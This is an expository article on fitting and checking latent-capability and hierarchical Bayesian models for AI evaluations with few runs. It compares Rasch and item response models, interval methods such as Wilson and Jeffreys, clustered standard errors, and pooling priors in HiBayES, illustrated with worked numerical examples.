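# Fitting and checking latent-capability models on a small number of AI evaluation runs

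## What an evaluation run records and what a latent capability is

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and records how it does on them. The tasks used to be mostly exam questions, but many are now long pieces of work, such as fixing a bug in a software project or proving a conjecture. For these, the record usually shows only whether the system succeeded or failed. People want to use such records to judge more generally how capable the system is, whether it is better than its predecessor, and how it would do on tasks nobody has tried yet.

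A latent-capability model is a statistical model that assumes that an unobserved quantity, capability, lies behind a system's successes and failures. The analyst uses the results to infer which values of that quantity could plausibly have produced them. The approach comes from the statistics of examinations. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) explicitly compares AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps with tools, to test-takers with a latent ability, and the tasks of a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks) to exam problems with a latent difficulty. But an examination board may have thousands of candidates, while the evaluator of an expensive agent may have one system, a dozen tasks and five attempts at each. With so few results, the conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and much of the subject consists of ways to check those assumptions.

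### The table of results

The data form a table in which each row is a system, each column is a task, and each cell holds the results of that system's runs, or attempts, at that task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI, calls this table the response matrix and says it underlies every kind of evaluation, from multiple-choice tests to web navigation. After one run, the cell holds a 1 or a 0. After five runs, it holds a count, such as 3 out of 5. If the benchmark awards partial credit, the cell holds a number between 0 and 1.

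Each row of the table represents one system, which is a trained network together with its scaffold, the software that gives the network tools, memory and rules for retrying. The scaffold contributes a good deal to success, so a capability estimated from the table partly reflects the scaffold, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The same agent run at two different settings also counts as two systems, because settings can change how often it succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at its recommended temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word) and 20.4% at temperature zero.

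The row also includes the spending limit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, treats an agent's score as a curve that depends on spending, and notes that evaluators typically report only the score at one fixed level. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also criticizes single scores for this reason, and its March 2026 results suggest that modest limits understate capability on cyber tasks. A 0 in the table therefore means that the system failed within its spending limit.

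Many cells are empty. LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, has 72 systems and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a result, because the older systems were tested on earlier editions with 713 or 880 problems. Because newer systems tend to be more capable, the gaps are related to capability, and an analyst who treats them as random will make errors.

### Why runs are scarce

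The main reason is money, since an agent may take dozens of steps on one task and call its network at every step. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for three leading networks in the same scaffold, using prices retrieved in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and one over the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. Five runs per task would cost five times as much, and a team still adjusting its agent pays again after every change.

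Larger comparisons cost far more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents on nine benchmarks under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on a single run per cell. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of eight runs per cell at roughly $320,000. On much harder problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI systems 68 open mathematical conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with up to $300 and 72 hours for each. A single attempt at every conjecture with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the five systems they tried, cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to more than $220,000. The official protocol, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), still gives each system one attempt per problem.

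*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats this as a purchasing problem in which the evaluator pays for one cell of the table at a time and sees its outcome. It simulates budgets from 1% to 25% of the cost of the full table. An evaluator with such a budget has to choose which kind of scarcity to accept, because runs can be scarce in three ways and each hides different information.

With only a few runs per task, a system's chance of success at each one remains uncertain. A system that fails its only run at a task might fail every time, or it might succeed on two attempts out of three.

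The fewer tasks an evaluation has, the more its result depends on which ones happened to be chosen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an evaluation as drawing a task from a large population of possible tasks and then drawing a run, which succeeds with a probability specific to that task. Repeating the same tasks averages out the variation between runs, but averaging out the variation from the choice of tasks requires more tasks.

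When only a few systems have been tested, the task difficulties are uncertain, because evaluators learn that a task is hard mainly by seeing which systems fail it. Two of the tables that Stanford AIMS Lab lists cover very few systems. CyBench, a set of security challenges, has 8 systems and 40 tasks, and ClineBench, a set of coding tasks, has 3 systems and 12 tasks.

Real datasets are often large in one dimension but small in another. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) gathered results from HAL and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The table below compares two of his datasets with two others. Each temperature setting in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment counts as a separate system.

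| Dataset | Systems | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Ndzomga) | 101 | 89 | 5 |
| USACO programming contests, from HAL (Ndzomga) | 13 | 307 | usually 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 12 | 500 | 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official runs (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 5 | 68 | 1 |

### Capability minus difficulty

The simplest latent-capability model gives every system one number, its capability, and every task one number, its difficulty. If p is the chance that the system succeeds in a run at the task, then

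logit(p) = capability − difficulty

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Solving the formula for p gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty))). If a system has capability 1.5 and a task has difficulty 0.5, the difference is 1, so the odds of success are e to the power 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and p is 0.73. On a task of difficulty 2.5, the difference is −1 and the same system succeeds with probability 0.27. When capability equals difficulty, p is one half.

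Statisticians call this the Rasch model. Its zero point is a convention, because adding 3 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Only differences have meaning, so a capability of 1.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which tasks lie at 0. If one system's capability is 1 higher than another's, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every task in the table.

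*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the formula to agents that attempt each of 250 defensive security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chances of success for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. The top tier is about 1.5 logits above the bottom one, so its odds of success are about 4.6 times as high. The fit places tasks on the same scale as agents, so it also predicts how many tasks the strongest agent would fail more often than not, which is 66 of the 250.

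A latent capability is a summary of results on a certain set of tasks under certain conditions. Nobody has located it inside the system. Whether one number is an adequate summary is an empirical question, and AI evaluation is better placed to answer it than school testing. A pupil answers each exam question essentially once, so the pupil's chance of success on it can't be estimated directly. An evaluator with enough money can run an AI system on the same task a hundred times and estimate p directly, a contrast drawn in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*. If one system then does better than another on mathematics but worse on coding, a model that gives each system a single capability number cannot reproduce the pattern.

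### From results to a posterior

Suppose the task of difficulty 0.5 is the only one, its difficulty is known, and a system has succeeded in 4 out of 5 runs. The usual method of estimating the system's capability uses three ideas.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results, calculated for each capability the system might have. The prior is a set of weights on those capabilities that expresses what the analyst believed before the runs. Multiply the two, rescale so that the weights add up to 1, and the outcome is the posterior, the analyst's distribution over capabilities once the results are in. Here is the whole calculation, with three candidate values and an invented prior that favours the low ones:

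| Capability | Chance of success per run | Likelihood of 4 out of 5 | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The results fit a capability of 3.5 slightly better than one of 0.5, yet the posterior gives 0.5 nearly four times the weight because the prior gives 0.5 much more weight. The prior has a lot of influence with five runs and would have much less with five hundred, so the choice of prior matters in small evaluations. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) bases the prior for a new agent on data, using a bell curve with the mean and spread of earlier agents' abilities, and then updates it with a few observed outcomes.

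A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior, often 95%. Under the model and the prior, the capability has a 95% probability of lying in a 95% interval. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing evaluations with few results, illustrates why a range is useful with a rule that treats a system as dangerous once it answers 25% of some set of questions correctly. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% call for the same level of concern, and a score alone gives no guidance on how to act near the threshold. An analyst can use the posterior to calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%.

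With one unknown, a computer can check a fine grid of candidate values, much as in the table above. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. One capability and twelve difficulties make thirteen unknowns, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁶ points. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the grid with a random walk. In its simplest version, the computer starts with a value for each unknown, proposes a small random change, and compares the prior times the likelihood before and after. It accepts the change if the product rises. If the product falls to a third of what it was, the computer accepts the change with probability one third and otherwise keeps the current values. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The computer records the values after each step, which are called draws, and analysts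 estimate probabilities by counting them. If 80% of the draws have a capability above 1, the posterior probability that the capability is above 1 is about 80%.

The condition "in the long run" matters because a walk that stops too early or gets stuck in one region still produces a list of draws, and that list can look normal.

### What one capability leaves out

The same system often gets different results on the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports that one system scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another. Scores over whole benchmarks vary less, but still enough to mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes by the same system. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove these gaps, because rounding in the arithmetic and the grouping of requests on shared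 hardware still vary. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies.

The basic formula already allows for some variation between runs. If p is 0.4, five runs will usually yield one, two or three successes. Within-system variability, often called within-model variability, means the differences among one system's results that its capability and the modelled difficulty of the tasks do not explain. A system may be unusually good at one task and unusually bad at another that is equally hard for other systems. A web service may go down for an afternoon and spoil every run made during that time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists further sources: ambiguous instructions, plugin errors, request rate limits, timeouts, and scoring rules that match answers loosely. This variability usually appears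 as overdispersion, a wider spread of success counts than independent runs with the modelled probability would give.

Leaving out such variability is one kind of misspecification, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. Assuming a single capability can be another, because it implies that the systems rank in the same order on every task, apart from chance. *HSPR* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each software agent one ability number and several further coordinates that describe how it departs from the common order. The basic model also assumes that, once capability and difficulty are known, one result carries no information about another. This could fail for seven of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom use, which concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different). They concede that one new insight might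 settle all seven, though they would find it surprising, and the seven successes would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

### Twelve tasks, five runs each

An invented dataset makes the difficulty concrete. One system has attempted 12 tasks, with 5 runs at each.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

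The system succeeded in 30 of 60 runs. It succeeded in every run on five tasks, failed in every run on four, and had mixed results on the other three, which are 25% of the tasks in this invented data. Real agents can show a similar pattern. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in five runs was 76.2%, and the expected share solved all five times was 49.1%, which leaves about 27% of tasks with mixed results.

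An analyst could report the 50% success rate with a margin of error, which requires no latent variable. Another could fit a hierarchical model, in which the twelve tasks' chances of success come from a common distribution, so that the estimate for each task also uses the results on the others. A third could add other systems' results on the same tasks and fit an item response model, which places all the systems on the same scale. The Rasch formula is the simplest such model.

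The three disagree largely about what the 60 results can support. That depends partly on whether five runs at one task are five separate pieces of evidence or something closer to one. A model with more unknowns is worth fitting only if fitting it to data of this size would recover their values if the model were true. The draws must also come from the posterior that the model implies, which a faulty sampler or a coding error can prevent. Even a correct posterior is of little use if data simulated from the fitted model look nothing like the observed five rows of fives and four of zeros.

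## The case for reporting success rates without a latent variable

Someone deciding whether to let an agent fix software faults wants to know what share of them it will fix. The agent's average success rate on a set of similar faults estimates that share directly, whereas a capability of 1.5 has to be combined with the difficulty of each fault to yield a forecast. An analyst can also calculate the average without a formula linking capability to difficulty or results from any other system. This matters a lot in a small evaluation, where the data may be too few to reveal that a formula is wrong. For the average to be a good forecast, the tasks need to be either the ones the user cares about or a fair sample of them, run under conditions close to those of actual use.

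### Two theories of capability

Averages are not free of theory, though. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what capability is. Evaluators who report an average usually assume classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It splits an observed score into a true score and an error, and assumes that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score. A system's capability is then its expected accuracy over the questions. Item response theory instead makes capability a parameter in a formula for the chance of success:

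logit(p) = a × capability − b

Here b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is 1 for every task.

Two systems with equal accuracy can get different capabilities from this formula if they solve tasks with different discriminations. Suppose two tasks both have b = 0, but the discrimination a is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. One system solves only the first task and another solves only the second, so both score 50%. The capability that makes these results most likely is 0.86 for the first system and −0.86 for the second. The Rasch model would give both systems 0.

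A supporter of success rates can take this as a warning. The gap between the two systems comes entirely from the discriminations, which an analyst normally estimates from other systems' results, and a small evaluation may have very few of those results. In Jo and Wilson's comparison, the average needs no additional data, while item response theory needs tasks with known parameters. However, they hold that no theory is strictly better than the others, and they think most AI evaluations assume one that is too simple. When they tested seven open networks on eight tasks, the average and item response theory generally ranked the networks alike.

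The wording of a question, the temperature and the surrounding instructions can each consistently raise or lower an AI system's score. Averaging a hundred runs with the same wording will not remove that wording's effect, so a success rate holds only for the conditions in which the evaluator measured it.

### Which repetition the standard error describes

A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. For the invented dataset of 12 tasks with five runs each and 30 successes in all, the standard error depends on what a repetition would change.

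| What a repetition would use | Standard error | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New runs at the same 12 tasks | 0.033 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 60 new tasks, one run each | 0.065 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 12 new tasks, five runs each | 0.134 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

The first figure uses only the variation among runs of the same task. It suits a user who cares only about these 12 tasks, although it is somewhat too small because the nine tasks with uniform results add nothing to it. The middle figure, the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 60, treats all 60 runs as independent, but they were five runs on each of 12 tasks. The last figure uses one success rate per task: five values of 1, four of 0, two of 0.4 and one of 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.463, and dividing by the square root of 12 gives 0.134.

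Evan Miller recommended a general version of the task-level calculation for AI evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He was concerned about questions that share a source, such as several questions about one passage, because a system that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova give his formula for the clustered standard error in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). It starts with the ordinary squared standard error. For each pair of results from the same cluster, it then adds the product of their deviations from the overall average, divided by the square of the number of results.

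In the invented dataset, each task is a cluster of five runs, and every run is 0.5 above or below the average. When a task's runs all succeed or all fail, the product of the deviations is 0.25 for each of the 20 ordered pairs of runs, which makes 5 for the task. The nine uniform tasks therefore contribute 45, and the three mixed ones bring the total down to 44. Dividing by 60² gives 0.0122, about three times the ordinary squared standard error of 0.0042. The square root of the sum of these two values is 0.128. This differs slightly from 0.134 because the formula in effect divides by 12, while the usual standard deviation divides by 11.

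Ignoring clusters can make intervals far too narrow. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested one small network on grade-school mathematics problems generated from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals that assume independence were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

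The clustered calculation is less helpful with few clusters because its result tends to be too small. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole templates, and its intervals had only 85% coverage with ten templates. Estimating the effect of templates from a separate pilot worked better. In the pilot, 74% of the variance was between templates, which implies that intervals for ten problems per template should be wider by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. Widening intervals in this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate, but it worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The figure of 0.134 may also be too small, since it is based on only 12 tasks.

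### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can be badly wrong, and the standard error is itself an estimate. If a system succeeds in all five runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. At other rates near 0% or 100%, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

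Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, from 1927, which contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. For five successes in five runs, it extends from 0.57 to 1. The second is a simple posterior based on a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After S successes in N runs, this posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For the same five successes, its middle 95% extends from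 0.54 to just under 1.

The posterior had an advantage in this comparison because the simulation drew its true rates from the same distribution that the posterior used as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried mismatched priors, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation. Neither replacement accounts for clustering. The Wilson interval for all 60 runs in the invented dataset is 0.38 to 0.62, hardly different from the one in the table. For clustered data, only a Bayesian hierarchical model reached the right coverage at every size Bowyer and colleagues tried.

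A larger set of simulations supports the Wilson interval without that advantage. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used them to choose the default methods of evalstats, a free software package for small AI evaluations. For results scored as success or failure, he fixed the true rate at 12 values from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark's average as the true value. The methods he tested included the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages, and the Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Beta posterior with a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1.

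| Coverage of 95% intervals | Simulated, 15 tasks | Simulated, 100 tasks | Worst simulated case | Real data, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% | 84.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% | 85.5% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

In one of the worst cases, the true rate is 2% and there are 15 tasks, so 74% of datasets contain no successes. For those datasets, the normal interval contains only zero and misses the true rate. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling a list of zeros yields only zeros. Both methods did better on the real data because its success rates were less extreme than the simulated ones.

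These results do not quite cover the 12-task dataset, because the package reports none for fewer than 15 items and Arawjo leaves the validation of its intervals for repeated runs to later work. An analyst could treat the 12 task averages as scores between 0 and 1 and use the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. This widens the interval to 0.21 to 0.79. In the simulations for scores of this kind, ordinary t intervals with 15 items contained the true mean 87.9% of the time, averaged over distributions that included very skewed ones. A variant computed on the logit scale reached 95.4%.

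Comparing two systems is easier if both have attempted the same tasks. The analyst subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task, which largely cancels out whatever makes the task hard for both, so no difficulty estimate is needed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for these paired results. Arawjo prefers an older formula by Bonett and Price because its worst coverage was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it runs much faster.

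### Updating one task at a time

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a system can do reliably. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate Beta posterior for the success rate of each task in the benchmark and updates it after every run. These posteriors can be used to calculate the distribution of the average success rate, the lowest success rate, or the number of tasks whose success rate exceeds some threshold.

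With the even prior, the method gives an average of 0.50 on the invented dataset, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.039. This is close to the 0.033 in the first row of the earlier table because both treat the 12 tasks as fixed. The threshold count is more informative. If a task has five successes in five runs, the probability that its true rate exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.47. Five tasks succeeded in every run, but the expected number of tasks with a true rate above 0.9 is only 2.3.

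Kher and colleagues found the same contrast in real results. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, an agent passed 17 of 27 questions in a single run with no randomness in its choice of words. After repeated runs with randomness, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was six. The two counts measure different things, but treating one pass as a sign of reliability would greatly overstate how reliable the agent is. The average pass rate also fell, from 63% in the single run to 54% in the repeated runs.

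Because the posteriors change after every run, the evaluator can use them to choose which task to run next. For each task, the evaluator calculates how much one more run is expected to reduce the variance of the threshold count, then picks the task with the largest reduction. In the invented dataset with a threshold of 0.9, that is one of the five tasks with a perfect record. Another success would leave it uncertain whether the task's success rate is above 0.9, but a failure would make that improbable. The mixed tasks are almost certainly below the threshold already, so running one of them again would reduce the variance less. If the threshold were 0.5, the next run would go to a task with two successes out of five.

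On the two agent benchmarks tested, this rule estimated the count with 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through all the tasks in order. On a benchmark of preferences between two systems, it saved more than half of the runs. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a system should refuse, it saved 54–84% with thresholds of 0.8 or lower but nothing with a threshold of 0.95. The system nearly always refused most of the requests, so at 0.95 both procedures used their runs to confirm high refusal rates.

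Because the tasks have separate priors, results on one task don't affect the estimate for another. If a system succeeds in all five runs of a task, the probability that its success rate on that task exceeds 0.9 is 0.47, whether it has aced every other task or failed them all. Kher and colleagues name sharing information among tasks as future work, along with generalising beyond the benchmark's own prompts.

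### Different tasks and different difficulties

A success rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. If one system solves 50% of 12 tasks and another solves 70% of 12 different ones, the second system may be more capable or may have had easier tasks, and better intervals cannot settle which. In an example from Jo and Wilson, a single network had the same accuracy on two sets of questions. Their item response analysis gave it a higher ability on one set because those questions were harder, a difference that the two accuracies alone do not reveal.

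The evaluator can avoid the problem by running every system on the same tasks, but this becomes expensive when the evaluator must rerun older systems for each new edition of a benchmark, and impossible once a developer has withdrawn them. Prediction raises a similar difficulty. A rate of 50% is a reasonable forecast for new tasks of the same kind and mix, but a forecast for a task known to be much harder than those 12 tasks requires an assumption about how success falls as difficulty rises.

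## The case for partial pooling across tasks, benchmarks and systems

If an agent has succeeded in nearly every run at eleven tasks, most people would expect it to do well on a similar twelfth. A hierarchical model can use the results from the first eleven because it assumes that the success rates of the groups in the data (tasks, benchmarks or systems) come from a common distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution from all the groups and uses it as the prior for each one, which pulls every group's estimate towards the common pattern. This is called partial pooling. The pull is strong for a group with five runs and weak for one with five hundred, so the method appeals most to evaluators with few or unevenly spread runs.

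### A fixed prior and an estimated one

Suppose that the success rates of similar tasks follow a Beta(4, 4) distribution, which is centred on 0.5 and has about 95% of its weight between 0.18 and 0.82. Using this distribution as a prior is equivalent to adding eight earlier runs, four of them successes. After S successes in N runs, the posterior mean is (4 + S) / (8 + N). Nine successes in ten runs give 13/18, or 0.72, and 90 successes in 100 give 94/108, or 0.87. The raw rate is 0.9 in both cases, but the ten-run estimate is closer to 0.5 because ten runs are weaker evidence that the task is so far from the typical one.

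If the true rates follow Beta(4, 4), pooling reduces error on average. With ten runs per task, the root-mean-square error is about 15 percentage points for the raw rate and 11 for the posterior mean. But pooling can increase the error for individual tasks. When a task's true rate is 0.9, the error rises from 9 points to 19 because pooling pulls the estimate towards 0.5. Anyone who cares more about one unusual task than about the whole set has a reason to object to pooling.

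So far the two 4s in Beta(4, 4) have been an assumption. The model becomes hierarchical when the analyst estimates them from the data instead. In the invented dataset of 12 tasks, nine had only successes or only failures. Among symmetric priors Beta(a, a), the value a = 0.17 makes these counts most likely. That prior has most of its weight near 0 and 1 and counts for only a third of a run. A task with five successes in five runs now gets an estimate of 0.97, whereas Beta(4, 4) would give 0.69. The probability that its true rate exceeds 0.9 is about 0.90, compared with 0.47 under the even prior of the previous section. These figures change because the other eleven tasks show that this system tends either to master a task or to fail it.

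Twelve tasks are too few to determine the value of *a* precisely, and values from about 0.04 to 0.55 fit the counts reasonably well. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that uses only the best-fitting value and ignores this uncertainty. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on *a* and averages over all the plausible values.

### The HiBayES equations

HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues present as robust even on small datasets, applies the same idea on the logit scale, with normal distributions in place of Beta ones. In their first use case, one system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. For domain j, the equations are:

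successes_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = domain_j

domain_j ~ Normal(m, σ_domain)

m = μ_overall + σ_overall × z

Each domain has its own value on the logit scale, and these values vary around a common mean m with standard deviation σ_domain. The priors are Normal(0, 1) for μ_overall and z, HalfNormal(0.5) for σ_overall, and HalfNormal(0.1) for σ_domain. HalfNormal(s) is the positive half of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

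The second use case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning, and has three levels:

system_i = μ_overall + σ_system × z_i

domain_ij = system_i + σ_domain × z_ij

subdomain_ijk = domain_ij + σ_subdomain × z_ijk

Each z has a Normal(0, 1) prior, and each of the three spreads has a HalfNormal(0.1) prior. A low score on one reasoning benchmark thus lowers the estimate for the same system on the other reasoning benchmark. But the two systems' coding effects are separate draws, so the equations cannot represent a benchmark being hard for both systems.

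Fitting these equations is one of eight steps in the workflow that Luettgau and colleagues recommend:

1. Choose the outcome and its distribution, such as a binomial for success counts.
2. Write the equations, with their levels and priors.
3. Simulate data from the priors to see whether they are reasonable.
4. Fit the model by MCMC.
5. Check the sampler and compare simulated data with the real data.
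6. Write alternative models of increasing complexity.
7. Select the one that fits best.
8. Plot the effects with their uncertainty and make predictions.

If a check in step 3 or 5 fails, the analyst goes back to the equations. Step 7 uses WAIC, an information criterion that estimates how well each model would predict new data. The software from Luettgau and colleagues is meant for analysts who have already explored their data and have candidate models in mind.

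### What the two use cases show

In the first use case, the posterior mean is 0.47 for coding, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.49, and 0.84 for reasoning, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.85. These are highest-density intervals, the narrowest ranges that hold 95% of the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues observe that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower and warn that they can lead to overconfidence. The comparison is uneven because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For coding, with 1,257 questions and a rate of 0.47, the standard error is 0.014, which gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.50. The same calculation for reasoning gives 0.83 to 0.85. The simple and hierarchical methods therefore agree almost exactly on the individual domains.

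The plain average and the hierarchical estimate give different figures for overall performance. The plain average over all 8,025 answers is 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is roughly two thirds, midway between the two domain rates. Averaging those two rates gives nearly the same figure without a hierarchical model, but a standard error estimated from two numbers is unreliable. Whether 78% or two thirds is the better summary depends on the mix of work the user has in mind.

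The second use case leads to the same conclusion. Conventional t-tests found GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The hierarchical model's intervals also put GPT-4o ahead, at 0.47 to 0.53 against 0.34 to 0.40 on DS-1000 and 0.80 to 0.83 against 0.75 to 0.78 on BoolQ. These intervals match the normal approximation to two decimals. The four benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions each, so pooling could change little. These examples show that the method runs and gives sensible answers on large benchmarks, but they don't support the claim that it is robust with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered data support that claim better, because only a hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size, but the simulations did not test HiBayES's priors.

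### Why the prior on the spread matters

More runs per group reveal each group's rate more precisely. The spread between groups is a different matter, because every group provides only one example of how far a group can lie from the mean. Suppose an analyst knew each group's value on the logit scale exactly and the values came from a normal distribution. The standard 95% interval for the distribution's standard deviation would still be very wide with few groups:

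| Number of groups | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 |

With two to four domains, benchmarks or systems, the data do little to rule out a large spread between them, so the prior on that spread strongly affects how much the model pools.

HalfNormal(0.1) is a very tight prior, because near a success rate of 50%, a change of 0.1 on the logit scale changes the rate by only 2.5 percentage points. For each of three priors, the table gives the gap, in percentage points, between a rate of 50% and the rate of a group one standard deviation above it. The last, Exponential(1), is an alternative in the HiBayES software.

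| Prior on the spread | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 8 points | 23 points |
| Exponential(1) | 17 points | 45 points |

How much this matters depends on the number of runs. *A Flat Connection* (Bindoff, 2026) calls the weight on the common mean the "prior fraction", also known in statistics as the pooling factor. If the spread is σ, the common distribution contributes 1/σ² of information, and n runs with success rate p contribute n × p × (1 − p). The prior fraction is the first amount divided by the sum of the two. With a spread of 0.1 and five runs at a success rate near 50%, it is 100 / 101.25, so almost 99% of the weight is on the common mean. A group would need 400 runs before its own results had as much weight as the common mean.

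Suppose a system succeeds in eight of ten runs in one domain and four of ten in another. If the overall rate stays at 60%, a between-domain spread of 0.1 gives estimates of 60.5% and 59.5%, while a spread of 1 gives 74% and 46%. Twenty runs are too few to tell which spread is right, so the first pair of estimates mostly reflects the prior. The tight prior is also hard to defend as cautious, because if the eight successes were in a hazardous domain, it would pull the estimate of a dangerous capability nearly 20 points below the observed 80%.

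The first use case in HiBayES avoids this problem because its dataset is large. On the logit scale, coding and reasoning are 1.78 apart, and the model's prior gives a gap of that size a probability of less than one in a million. Taken alone, the two domain values imply a spread of at least 0.56. With the HalfNormal(0.1) prior, the posterior for the spread peaks near 0.35, a compromise between the prior and the data. Even then, the common mean has less than 3% of the weight in the coding estimate, because there are over a thousand coding answers. The same equations would give a very different result in a study with ten runs per domain.

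Pooling also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one group to do better than another. If the analyst knows that one benchmark is much harder, they can add its difficulty to the model as a predictor and pool the remaining differences between benchmarks.

### Prior predictive checks

An analyst can discover a prior like this before collecting any results by running a prior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from each draw and judges whether the simulated data are plausible. *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide from ArviZ, a software project for Bayesian analysis, emphasises that this judgement must come from knowledge of the subject rather than from the observed data. If the simulations look wrong, the analyst changes the prior or the likelihood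 and repeats the check.

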